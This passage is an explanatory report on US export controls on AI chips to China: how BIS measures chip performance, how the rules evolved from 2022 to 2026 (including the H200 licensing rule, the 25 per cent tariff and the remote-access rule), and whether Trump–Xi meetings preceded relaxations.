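# US chip export controls on China: whether leader-level talks lead to relaxation, and what relaxation would do to China's access to computing power

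## Background: what the controls cover and how chips become computing power

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips that train and run advanced artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides whether to grant the licences companies need to ship controlled products. The controls also cover computers and supercomputers that contain these chips, the fast memory the chips use and the machines that make them. BIS explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that such chips could help China develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems.

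The controls have since become a subject of talks between the two countries' presidents. In December 2025 Donald Trump said he had told Xi Jinping that Washington would let the American chip designer Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, according to Gulf News' *Trump says US will allow sale of Nvidia AI chips to China*. This raises the questions of whether more talks between the leaders could lead to more relaxation, meaning any US step that lets China obtain more or better computing power, and how much computing power such a step would bring.

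Whether leader-level talks lead to relaxation and what relaxation would do to China's access to computing power are separate questions. Washington can license a chip that Beijing then discourages its companies from buying. When BIS eased its policy on the H200 in January 2026, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, was already describing China as "rejecting" the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). China's computing power would still change if the talks failed completely, because Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, buy smuggled ones and use chips made at home.

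### What an AI chip does

An AI model consists largely of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters. To process a sentence or an image, a computer repeatedly multiplies the input by these weights and adds up the results. An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor with many arithmetic units that do these multiplications in parallel. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, an AI chip has two main parts: a logic die, which calculates, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the die that hold data and move it to and from the die.

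Training sets the weights. A developer runs huge amounts of data through the model, measures the errors, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats. For the largest models, this takes tens of thousands of chips working on one job. Running a finished model, called inference, does not change the weights. It has two stages. In the prefill stage, the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the decode stage, it produces the answer piece by piece and must read the weights from memory again for each piece.

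Different jobs therefore depend on different parts of the hardware. Prefill mostly needs speed, while decode mostly needs memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and logic. Training needs both, plus fast links between chips, because every chip must keep exchanging results with the others and sits idle while it waits. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has built its product line around this division. Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, presented two versions of the company's Ascend 950 with the same logic die. The 950PR has cheaper memory and is meant for prefill, while the 950DT has faster memory and is meant for decode and training.

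### How US rules measure a chip

BIS measures speed by total processing performance (TPP). The formula appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step (D = A × B + C) contains one multiplication and one addition, which is why the formula includes a factor of 2. Datasheets usually count both operations already, so in practice the calculation is the datasheet speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length.

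The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, and multiplying operations per second by bit length puts the different formats on one scale. In BIS's example, a chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second and one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second both have a TPP of 4,800. If a chip scores differently in different formats, the highest score counts.

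NVIDIA (2023) lists the H200 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, with the footnote "With sparsity". Sparsity is a technique for skipping part of the calculation. Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* (2025) explains that it tends to make a model less accurate and takes extra work in training, and that the dense figure (without sparsity) is the true performance of the hardware. BIS counts only dense speed. For the older H100, which has the same listed speeds, NVIDIA states that the figures halve without sparsity. Half of 3,958 is 1,979, and 1,979 × 8 gives a TPP of 15,832, or roughly 15,800.

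That is more than three times the 4,800 at which a data-centre chip needs a licence for export to any country. Some slower chips need one too, because BIS also considers performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls into the strictest category if its density reaches 5.92. Without this second test, a designer could avoid the licence requirement by dividing one large chip into several small ones and selling them together. The H200 exceeds the density threshold as well. EvoKernel's *NVIDIA H200 SXM 141GB* lists its die area as 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19.

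The table shows the same calculation for the chips that matter most for China. Nvidia's Blackwell generation follows the H200's, and Rubin follows Blackwell.

| Chip | Peak dense speed (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 at 8 bits | about 2,400 | 4.0 | 2024 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 at 8 bits | about 15,800 | 3.35 | 2022 |
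| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 at 8 bits | about 15,800 | 4.8 | 2024 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 13,500 at 4 bits | about 54,000 | 8 | 2025 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 35,000 at 4 bits | about 140,000 | 22 | 2026 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 at 8 bits | about 8,000 | 4 | late 2026 |

The H100 and H200 figures come from Nvidia's datasheets, the B300's speed and bandwidth from Epoch AI, and the Ascend's figures from Xu. The Rubin and H20 rows are less certain. The Rubin row uses the training speed Nvidia announced, and the H20 row uses commonly cited specifications for the chip, which Nvidia slowed down to fit the 2023 rules. When the H200 decision came out, Gulf News quoted Alex Stapp of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, as calling the H200 "6x more powerful" than the H20, which is close to the table's ratio of about 6.7.

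### What the measure leaves out

The H100 and the H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 moves data to and from memory over 40% faster. How much the extra speed helps depends on the computing task, as a rough calculation shows.

Take a model with 70 billion weights, each stored in 8 bits, so that the whole model fills 70 gigabytes. To produce one word-piece of an answer for one user, the chip must read all 70 gigabytes. On an H200 this takes about 15 milliseconds. The arithmetic for that word-piece, about two operations per weight, takes less than a tenth of a millisecond at peak speed. The H20 needs about 17.5 milliseconds for the same read, so it is only a fifth slower, although its TPP is less than a sixth of the H200's. Now give both chips a prompt of 10,000 word-pieces to process at once. The H200 needs at least 0.7 seconds and the H20 about 4.7. (Operators of real services narrow the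 difference between the two cases by answering many users at once, so that a single read of the weights serves all of them.)

A chip with a low TPP can therefore be useful for running models but poor for training them. Comparisons with Huawei also depend on the measure used. At Epoch AI's assumed prices of $40,000 for Nvidia's B300 and $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT, the B300 offers about 3.4 times as much speed per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. The B300's TPP is also based on 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200 does not support, so a developer who trains with longer numbers would gain less from Blackwell than the table suggests.

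TPP does not account for the links between chips. According to Nvidia, the H200 can exchange data with neighbouring chips at 900 gigabytes a second. Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. One of its systems connects 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's comparable rack, and Xu announced another with up to 8,192. Xu said that existing technology provided only about a fifth of the bandwidth needed between chips in separate cabinets, so Huawei had to redesign its optical parts and write a new protocol.

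Nvidia's programming tools are also much more mature than Huawei's, so developers get a larger share of the advertised speed out of Nvidia's chips. An organisation's compute, the amount of calculation it can carry out, is therefore the number of its chips, times their peak speed, times the share of that speed it manages to use. Analysts can often estimate the number of chips and look up their speed, but they usually have to guess the share used, and many estimates leave it out. Epoch AI, for instance, converts chips into "H100-equivalents" by comparing their TPP with the H100's. By this measure, a 950DT counts as about half an H100 and a B300 as about 3.4 H100s. Epoch AI warns that the real performance of Huawei's chips is probably lower than the conversion implies.

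### How a licence works and who decides

A company that wants to sell a controlled chip to China applies to BIS online. The application must state the combined TPP of all the chips in the order, according to CustomsMobile, which republishes the regulations. Officials then review it under the licensing policy for that chip and buyer. If the policy is a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a special reason to approve. In a case-by-case review, they judge the application on stated conditions without presuming refusal.

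The line between the two policies currently runs just above the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The seller must show, among other things, that the sale will not delay orders from American customers, that an independent American laboratory will test the chips before export, and that the buyer will screen anyone who uses them over a network. The seller's total sales of that chip to China also cannot exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. Faster chips remain under a presumption of denial. Sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country do too, because the policy depends on where the parent company is headquartered as well as where the chips are going.

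Under the 2026 rule, BIS shares each decision with "reviewing agencies", in practice the departments of Defense, State and Energy. BIS and these departments all answer to the president, who can change the policy. Trump announced the H200 decision on social media in December 2025, and BIS issued the rule the following month. BIS can move that quickly because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it change its rules without advance notice or public comment. A president who relaxes the controls after a summit can therefore tighten them again just as fast.

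Congress can take some of this discretion away by amending the 2018 act, which it passed as part of that year's defence bill, or by forbidding particular sales. It was trying to do so in December 2026, when the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, included language from three bills on chip exports (Hindustan Times, *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions*, 2026). One of these would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). A president can veto a bill, and Congress can override the veto only with two-thirds majorities in both houses. But vetoing the defence bill is awkward for any president, because the armed forces depend on it and Congress has passed one every year for over half a century. *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation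 to rein in chip sales* (Marketplace, 2026) suggested that Trump might have no choice but to bargain.

### The forms that relaxation can take

Washington could relax the controls in several ways, though public debate tends to treat relaxation as a yes-or-no decision about one chip. The options differ in how visible they are and how soon they would increase China's computing power.

- BIS can raise a performance limit. To bring the B300 under case-by-case review it would have to raise two, since the chip exceeds both the TPP limit and the memory limit.
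- It can leave the limits alone and replace a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, as it did for the H200.
- It can grant more licences, or larger ones, under rules that stay the same. Outsiders would find this hard to see, because the law generally requires BIS to keep licensing information confidential, with an exception for requests from the responsible committees of Congress.
- It can suspend a rule or delay its start. The trade truce of October 2025, in which both countries suspended some tariffs and export controls, worked this way.
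- It can loosen the limits on remote access, the use of chips over a network. No chip would have to cross a border.
- It can allow sales of HBM, which it controls separately from finished AI chips.
- It can allow sales of more advanced chipmaking tools.

HBM and chipmaking tools differ from the other controlled items because they would increase what China can make. Epoch AI considers memory the main bottleneck in Huawei's current production, so imported HBM could let Huawei make more Ascend chips fairly quickly. New tools would take longer to have an effect because a factory has to install them and learn to produce enough working chips with them. A concession on either could easily look minor next to the sale of a famous Nvidia chip but matter more in the long run.

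### Four routes to compute

A Chinese company can get computing power by four routes. The simplest is licensed purchase, in which an American company obtains a licence and ships the chips to China. This is also the only route that needs the consent of both governments, since Beijing can block or discourage the import.

Rental abroad means that a data-centre operator in a third country owns the chips and a Chinese company uses them over the internet. The company can train or run a model without importing any hardware, but it loses access if Washington blocks such rentals or the operator ends the contract.

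Diversion is the movement of controlled chips to a buyer or country without the required license. Typically, a company in a permitted country orders the chips and resells them. Buyers pay more because of the risk, and they may not get the manufacturer's support.

Finally, there are Chinese-made chips, chiefly Huawei's, though these have also relied on foreign parts. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, that found logic dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled both. As those stocks run down, its output increasingly depends on what Chinese factories can produce and how much foreign memory it can still smuggle in.

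These routes partly replace one another, which complicates any estimate of what relaxation would add. A company that receives a thousand licensed H200s may cancel a rental contract in another country or order fewer Ascend chips, and its compute then grows by less than a thousand H200s' worth. A company so short of chips that it takes everything it can get from every route would gain nearly the full thousand.

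## The rules themselves: how the controls were built, loosened and extended, 2022 to 2026

The first rule, issued in October 2022, covered only two of these four routes. It limited which chips China could buy and which chips Chinese factories could make, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. BIS spent the next four years closing gaps that companies had found in its rules, but it left the rental gap open until November 2026. During those years, the Trump administration loosened the controls twice, by dropping a rule just before companies had to comply with it and by allowing sales of the H200 to China.

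### October 2022: chips, supercomputers and tools

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created two product categories, 3A090 for high-performance chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Companies needed a licence to send either to China, and BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial. It also began to require licences for less advanced items bound for Chinese supercomputers.

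A chip fell under 3A090 only if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure that BIS now calls TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, then the usual chip for training large models, met both conditions. It performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

Factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's chips, so restricting only shipments from the United States would have achieved little. BIS therefore relied on foreign direct product rules, which extend American licence requirements to goods made abroad with American technology, software or machines. The 2022 rule introduced two of these, one for advanced chips and one for supercomputers. BIS also extended an older one to 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List, a US list of foreign organisations that need a licence to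 receive American goods.

BIS restricted chipmaking equipment for Chinese factories that make logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, or advanced memory. Americans also needed a licence to support such factories. BIS was more lenient with factories in China whose owners had their headquarters in the United States or an allied country, and would judge their applications case by case. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* called the controls "unprecedented".

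BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. It said it no longer wanted to rely on what a seller knew about a buyer, because China's policy of military-civil fusion removes barriers between civilian and defence industry and makes it harder to tell what a product is for. BIS therefore required a licence for American help to advanced chip factories even where nobody could determine the final use. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the H200 rule of 2026, under which sellers certify that their Chinese buyers are not military.

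Nvidia found the gap in the chip limits within weeks. It made Chinese versions of its chips, the A800 and later the H800, which calculated almost as fast as the originals but exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 kept the H100's TPP, far above the limit, and Chinese companies could buy it without a licence until late 2023. Slower links hurt training on many chips at once, though developers can arrange the work so that the chips exchange less data.

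The controls on chipmaking tools had a different weakness, because the United States had imposed them alone. Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the most important tools, and their governments did not adopt similar limits until 2023.

### October 2023: the limits redrawn

A year after the first rule, BIS stopped using interconnect bandwidth, the speed of a chip's links, to identify restricted chips, according to the National Law Review. Nvidia had designed the A800 and H800 to avoid the bandwidth limit. TPP alone could now put a chip in the strictest category, and BIS added a second test, performance density. BIS said it was closing loopholes, and press sources expected further updates at least once a year, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

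Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) notes that BIS added entries ending in ".z" to other product categories, so that a restricted chip stays restricted when a company sells it inside another product, such as an encryption device. The rule also extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries. It applied the requirement to companies with a parent in China wherever they operate, so a Chinese company could no longer avoid it by ordering the chips through a subsidiary abroad.

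BIS kept a lower tier for mid-range data-centre chips. It covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's H20 narrowly misses both tests. Its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, below the first test's minimum of 2,400. It uses the same 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon as the H100, with much of the arithmetic capacity switched off, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9, below the second test's minimum of 3.2.

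Switching off arithmetic units does not reduce a chip's memory bandwidth, and the 2023 rule set no limit on memory. The H20 therefore kept the bandwidth that makes a chip good at producing answers, and Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence until April 2025, when the US government imposed a licence requirement on that chip specifically.

### December 2024 and January 2025: memory, tools and foundries

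In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) controlled HBM with bandwidth above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which included all HBM then in production. South Korean companies make most of the world's supply, so BIS again had to claim authority over foreign products.

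The same rule covered more kinds of chipmaking equipment and made clear that a software key, the code that unlocks a design or manufacturing program, can also need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in the rule's abstract that the new foreign direct product rules were meant to impair the ability of certain countries and organisations to produce advanced chips. The rule was aimed at what Huawei and its suppliers could build, whereas earlier rules had mostly limited what China could buy.

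The HBM rule came late, however, more than two years after the first chip limits. Until then, Chinese companies had been free to buy HBM, and Huawei had built up the stock that its 2025 production drew on. The rule also covered only HBM sold as a separate product. HBM already mounted beside a processor fell under the rules for that processor, so every H20 that entered China came with HBM. BIS exempted the Netherlands, Japan and other allies from the new foreign product rule on tools, leaving their governments to decide what their own companies could sell.

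The Biden administration issued two more rules in its last days, in January 2025. Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) groups them with the December rule in a series that ran into the first weeks of Trump's second term. One of the January rules concerned foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. A foundry knows a customer's name and design, but it may not know who is behind the customer. TSMC had made the logic dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C even though American rules already barred it from supplying Huawei.

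The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded by requiring foundries and packaging companies to presume that any advanced logic chip was now a restricted data-centre chip. They could overcome the presumption if BIS had approved the designer, if the designer met the rule's criteria for authorisation, or if an approved packaging company vouched for the chip, for example by confirming that it had too few transistors to be a large AI accelerator.

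### The AI Diffusion Rule, issued and abandoned

The second rule of January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the entire world. It also controlled model weights for the first time, but only for certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private.

The rule sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen close allies could keep buying much as before, while countries under an arms embargo remained barred. The remaining countries, which made up most of the world, were each capped at 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, though individual companies could get more by meeting security standards. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* described the rule's two purposes as keeping advanced AI from malicious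 actors and supplying countries and companies willing to accept safeguards.

The ceiling was the important part for China's access to compute, because it would have limited how many chips could accumulate in countries such as Malaysia, where resellers could divert them and Chinese companies could rent them. But the ceiling never took effect. Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. Two days before that date, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and that officials would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the decision partly to protests from industry and from America's partners.

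BIS left the regulation in place for another eighteen months after the announcement. It still formally required a licence to export a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 to any country. Exporters had been told to disregard much of the text, but Morrison Foerster says it was unclear which parts still applied, since some restated older BIS guidance.

### January 2026: the H200 rule, condition by condition

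The rule that opened sales of the H200 kept the chip on the control list, so every sale still needs a licence. On 15 January 2026, the rule changed how officials review licence applications, but only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

The Bureau of Industry and Security evidently set the TPP limit just above that of the MI325X, one of the two chips it gave as examples. The MI325X, from Nvidia's American competitor AMD, performs about 2,615 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of roughly 20,900, and has a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. The other example, the H200, is well inside both limits.

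To move from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, the seller has to certify a long list of things and supply the supporting data:

- The seller must tell BIS how many units of the chip it has shipped to customers in the United States, give the chip's technical figures and explain any change to them since launch.
- American customers' orders for any of the seller's advanced chips must not suffer delay, and the exports must not take up foundry capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for users in the United States.
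- Total TPP exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of the total TPP of the same product shipped for use in the United States, counted from the product's launch to the date of the application.
- The buyer must not be a military or intelligence user or appear on the Entity List, and no such organisation may receive remote access to the chips.
- The Chinese recipient must describe its physical security and how it screens customers. The seller must also give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other countries, including Russia and Iran.
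- A recipient that rents out the chips may not pass on the weights of models trained on them to users whom the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.
- An independent laboratory must test every shipment in the United States before export.

If the seller fails to provide the certification, the presumption of denial returns. It still applies to chips shipped to China from any country other than the United States.

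All H200s have the same TPP, so for this chip the 50 per cent cap works as a simple count. If American customers had received a million H200s since 2024, Nvidia could send up to 500,000 to China. The base includes past sales, which made the cap generous from the first day. But the cap grows only while Americans keep buying the H200, and they have been moving to Blackwell and Rubin. A chip that Nvidia designed for China alone would have no American sales and therefore a cap of zero. Under this rule, Nvidia could not return to designing a new chip for each new limit, as it did with the H800 and H20.

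Laboratory testing checks that the chips are as slow as the seller claims, but it doesn't help establish what happens to them after they arrive. The laboratory can test a sample of a batch instead of every chip, and it must have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee.

To enforce the ban on military users, BIS relies mainly on information that the Chinese buyer gives the American seller, who passes it to BIS. The bureau said it would routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by any method it thought appropriate. But checking a customer list or a guarded building inside China is much harder than checking Nvidia's shipping records, and the published rule sets no schedule of inspections after delivery, although officials can attach further conditions to a licence. If military-civil fusion makes a product's final use as hard to determine as BIS argued in 2022, the ban is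 probably the weakest condition. The cap and the performance limits are the strongest, because BIS can check them without China's help.

### The 25 per cent payment

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that he would allow the sales "in exchange for a 25% fee for the U.S. government", in the words of the law firm Pillsbury. The export rule contains no such fee. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) suggests that the payment became a tariff, since the government raised tariffs on semiconductors with the same performance thresholds when it changed the export policy.

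The United States can use an import tariff to collect money on sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China because the chips pass through American customs on the way. They come from Taiwan, and to qualify for case-by-case review they must be tested by a laboratory in the United States and then exported to China from there. The importer pays 25 per cent of their declared value, so the duty on a chip declared at $30,000 would be $7,500. The declared value can be lower than the price the Chinese customer finally pays, in which case the government receives less than a quarter of the sale. Customs law also normally lets importers reclaim duty on goods that they export again, so the tariff raises money only if the government withholds that refund.

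Collecting the money directly would have been legally risky. The Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The government may charge exporters for a service, but the charge has to match the service. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court barred the government from collecting a harbour charge on exports because the charge was based on the cargo's value, not on use of the harbour. A charge of a quarter of a chip's price would be hard to defend as the cost of processing a licence application. The Export Control Reform Act also forbids any fee for submitting or considering such an application.

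The tariff avoids both problems on its face. Under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, a president can tax imports that threaten national security, and the tax is due before the export begins. But a court might look past the tariff's form to its effect. In *Cornell v. Coyne* (1904) the Supreme Court upheld a tax on cheese that a manufacturer had made for export, but that tax also applied to the same kind of cheese sold to Americans. The chip tariff exempts imports for American data centres and several other domestic uses, so much of the burden falls on chips that are about to leave the country. A challenger could argue that it is in effect an export tax collected at import. The government would also have to explain how chips that stay only long enough to be tested threaten national security as imports.

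The importer that pays the tariff has the clearest grounds to sue, but it may well need the same government's goodwill for its next licence. The arrangement could therefore last for years without a ruling. If a court did strike down the tariff, the export rule would remain in force, because the two are separate legal acts. The H200 would become cheaper to export, but the administration would lose its revenue from the sales, which is one reason to keep approving them.

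### November 2026: licences for remote access

The rules described so far did little to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power, because BIS did not treat renting as an export. It issued an opinion in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network is not an export, and confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian data centre could therefore buy chips that China could not and let a Chinese company use them remotely without breaking American export rules.

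The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of that gap from 19 November 2026. The accompanying announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and that the bureau wanted to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. The rule's preamble says the restrictions will make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips.

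A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to certain data centres, in any country. The requirement applies if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026) counts more than 20 embargoed countries in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

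Dividing the threshold by the TPP of each chip shows how much hardware this is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H200s

The same threshold equals about 222 of Nvidia's B300s, or roughly three racks of 72, and about 86 Rubin chips. A data centre big enough to train the largest models would far exceed it. A Chinese start-up could stay under it while adapting an existing model or serving a modest number of users. Because BIS set the limit in TPP, the permitted number of chips falls with each faster generation, while the permitted amount of computing stays roughly the same.

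Morrison Foerster describes several provisions against evasion. Data centres count as one if they are networked to share resources and balance work as a single system. The licence requirement also applies when a data centre changes its use. For example, an operator that bought chips for European customers needs a licence before it gives Chinese customers more than the threshold, even if it bought the chips from another owner. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the controls.

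Under the threshold as Morrison Foerster explains it, a Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H200s in each of ten unconnected data centres without any of the ten needing a licence. Without fast links between the sites, the 7,000 chips would be poor for training one large model, but they could answer users' requests well. The exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online service shows each user, is another gap. The same chips can train a language model, so preventing misuse of the exemption depends largely on whether a data centre knows what its tenants are running.

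Officials will review applications under the new rule case by case, so the policy on renting chips is milder than the policy on buying them. A supplier that wants to sell H200s to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary faces a presumption of denial, but a Malaysian operator that wants to rent the same chips to that company does not. The new rule tightened the controls, but it also gave Washington a way to relax them later, one licence at a time and largely out of public view.

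Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". They already have their current chips, so they risk losing access to newer ones. Morrison Foerster also warns that BIS made "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments, which could matter to operators who had relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014.

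To limit diversion, the rule also extends the licence requirement for advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The exemption covers only this requirement, so an American cloud company in Singapore that serves Chinese customers above the threshold still falls under the remote-access control. BIS listed possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and a worse standing in the export control system.

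Foundries lost some of the ways to overcome the presumption that they are making a restricted chip, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. Finally, BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. The licence requirement, which had on paper covered every destination, now covers only the groups of countries that BIS had listed before the Diffusion Rule, plus the five new ones. BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

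### How quickly the executive can change them

BIS made all of these changes without a vote in Congress, and some within days. Parts of the 2022 rule took effect on 7 October, six days before it appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The H200 rule took effect 38 days after Trump announced the policy. The remote-access rule took effect three days after BIS put it on public display, and the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027, two months after it took effect.

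The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can make smaller changes even faster. In April 2026, four days before a deadline in the foundry rule, it postponed the deadline by at least eight months (BIS 2026). Under the H200 rule, BIS can revoke a testing laboratory's approval at any time and for any reason. Exporters that use the laboratory then lose case-by-case review until they find another, so BIS could interrupt sales without changing the rule.

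Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend towards tighter controls, "albeit in fits and starts". Most of the rules support that view. Both exceptions are recent, though, and came from the administration that would negotiate any further relaxation. That administration opened H200 sales in January 2026 but restricted rentals ten months later, so its loosening of one control is weak evidence of how it will treat the others.

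The rules also give almost no indication of how many chips reached China. To estimate the paperwork, BIS expected the H200 policy to bring in 100 more licence applications a year, but it did not predict how many it would approve. One application can cover a few hundred chips or many thousands, and a Chinese customer may never take delivery of chips that Washington has licensed.

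## The record of leader-level meetings: what happened to the controls before and after each

BIS can change the controls within days, so any relaxation that results from talks between the presidents should appear in the rules soon after a meeting. The table lists twelve meetings and calls since 2018, with the main changes to Chinese companies' access to American technology in the 90 days before and after each. Numbers in brackets are days from the meeting, and "listed" means added to the Entity List. The first two rows are precedents from Trump's first term. The other ten are the seven in-person meetings since the first chip rule of October 2022 and the three calls Trump held with Xi as president in 2025.

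| Meeting or call | Did they discuss chips? | Changes in the 90 days before | Changes in the 90 days after | Direction afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call, 8 May 2018 | Trump said Xi had asked for help for ZTE | Ban on supplying ZTE (22) | Ban lifted (66) | Looser |
| Osaka, 29 June 2019 | Yes, sales to Huawei | Huawei listed (44); five supercomputing organisations listed (8) | Licences promised (0); 46 more Huawei affiliates listed (51) | Mixed |
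| Bali, 14 November 2022 | Indirectly: Xi criticised a "technology war" | First chip rule (38) | Three dozen organisations listed (31) | Tighter |
| Woodside, 15 November 2023 | Xi objected to export controls | Chip limits redrawn (29) | No major change | None |
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Xi objected to technology restrictions | Curbs on some chipmaking tools (72) | HBM and tools rule (16); Diffusion and foundry rules (about 60) | Tighter |
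| Call, 5 June 2025 | Not by name | H20 restricted (57); Diffusion Rule dropped (23); chip-design software restricted (late May) | Software curbs lifted (27); H20 licences promised (39) | Looser |
| Call, 19 September 2025 | Not in either government's account | H20 licences (42); 23 Chinese organisations listed (7) | Subsidiaries rule issued (10) and suspended (52); H200 sales announced (80) | Tighter, then looser |
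| Busan, 30 October 2025 | Yes, but not Blackwell | H20 licences (83); subsidiaries rule issued (31) | Subsidiaries rule suspended (11); H200 sales announced (39) and rule in force (77) | Looser |
| Call, 24 November 2025 | Not in either government's account | Subsidiaries rule issued (56) and suspended (14) | H200 sales announced (14) and rule in force (52) | Looser |
| Beijing, 14–15 May 2026 | American accounts conflict | Foundry deadline postponed (April); H200 licences for about ten buyers (date unclear) | No major change | None |
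| Washington, 24 September 2026 | Xi wanted easier chip exports | No major change | Remote-access rule (53) | Tighter so far |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Yes, by Trump's account | Remote-access rule (3) | None by 5 December | Still open |

The table leaves out a few other calls, including one between Joe Biden and Xi in April 2024 and one between Trump and Xi in February 2026.

### The precedents: ZTE and Huawei

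In April 2018 BIS banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, for seven years. A year earlier ZTE had admitted illegal shipments to Iran, and it had then misled officials about disciplining the employees involved. Its products depended on American chips, and within a month it stopped its main operations. On 13 May, five days after a call with Xi, Trump announced on social media that he and Xi were working to get ZTE "back into business, fast", and that he had told the Commerce Department to make it happen. In June ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior managers, and accept compliance monitors chosen by BIS. BIS lifted the ban on 13 July.

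No later relaxation is as plainly tied to Xi. Trump said Xi had asked for the favour, and he overrode a penalty that his own officials had imposed a few weeks before. The Senate voted to restore the ban in its version of that year's defence bill, but the final bill left the ban out.

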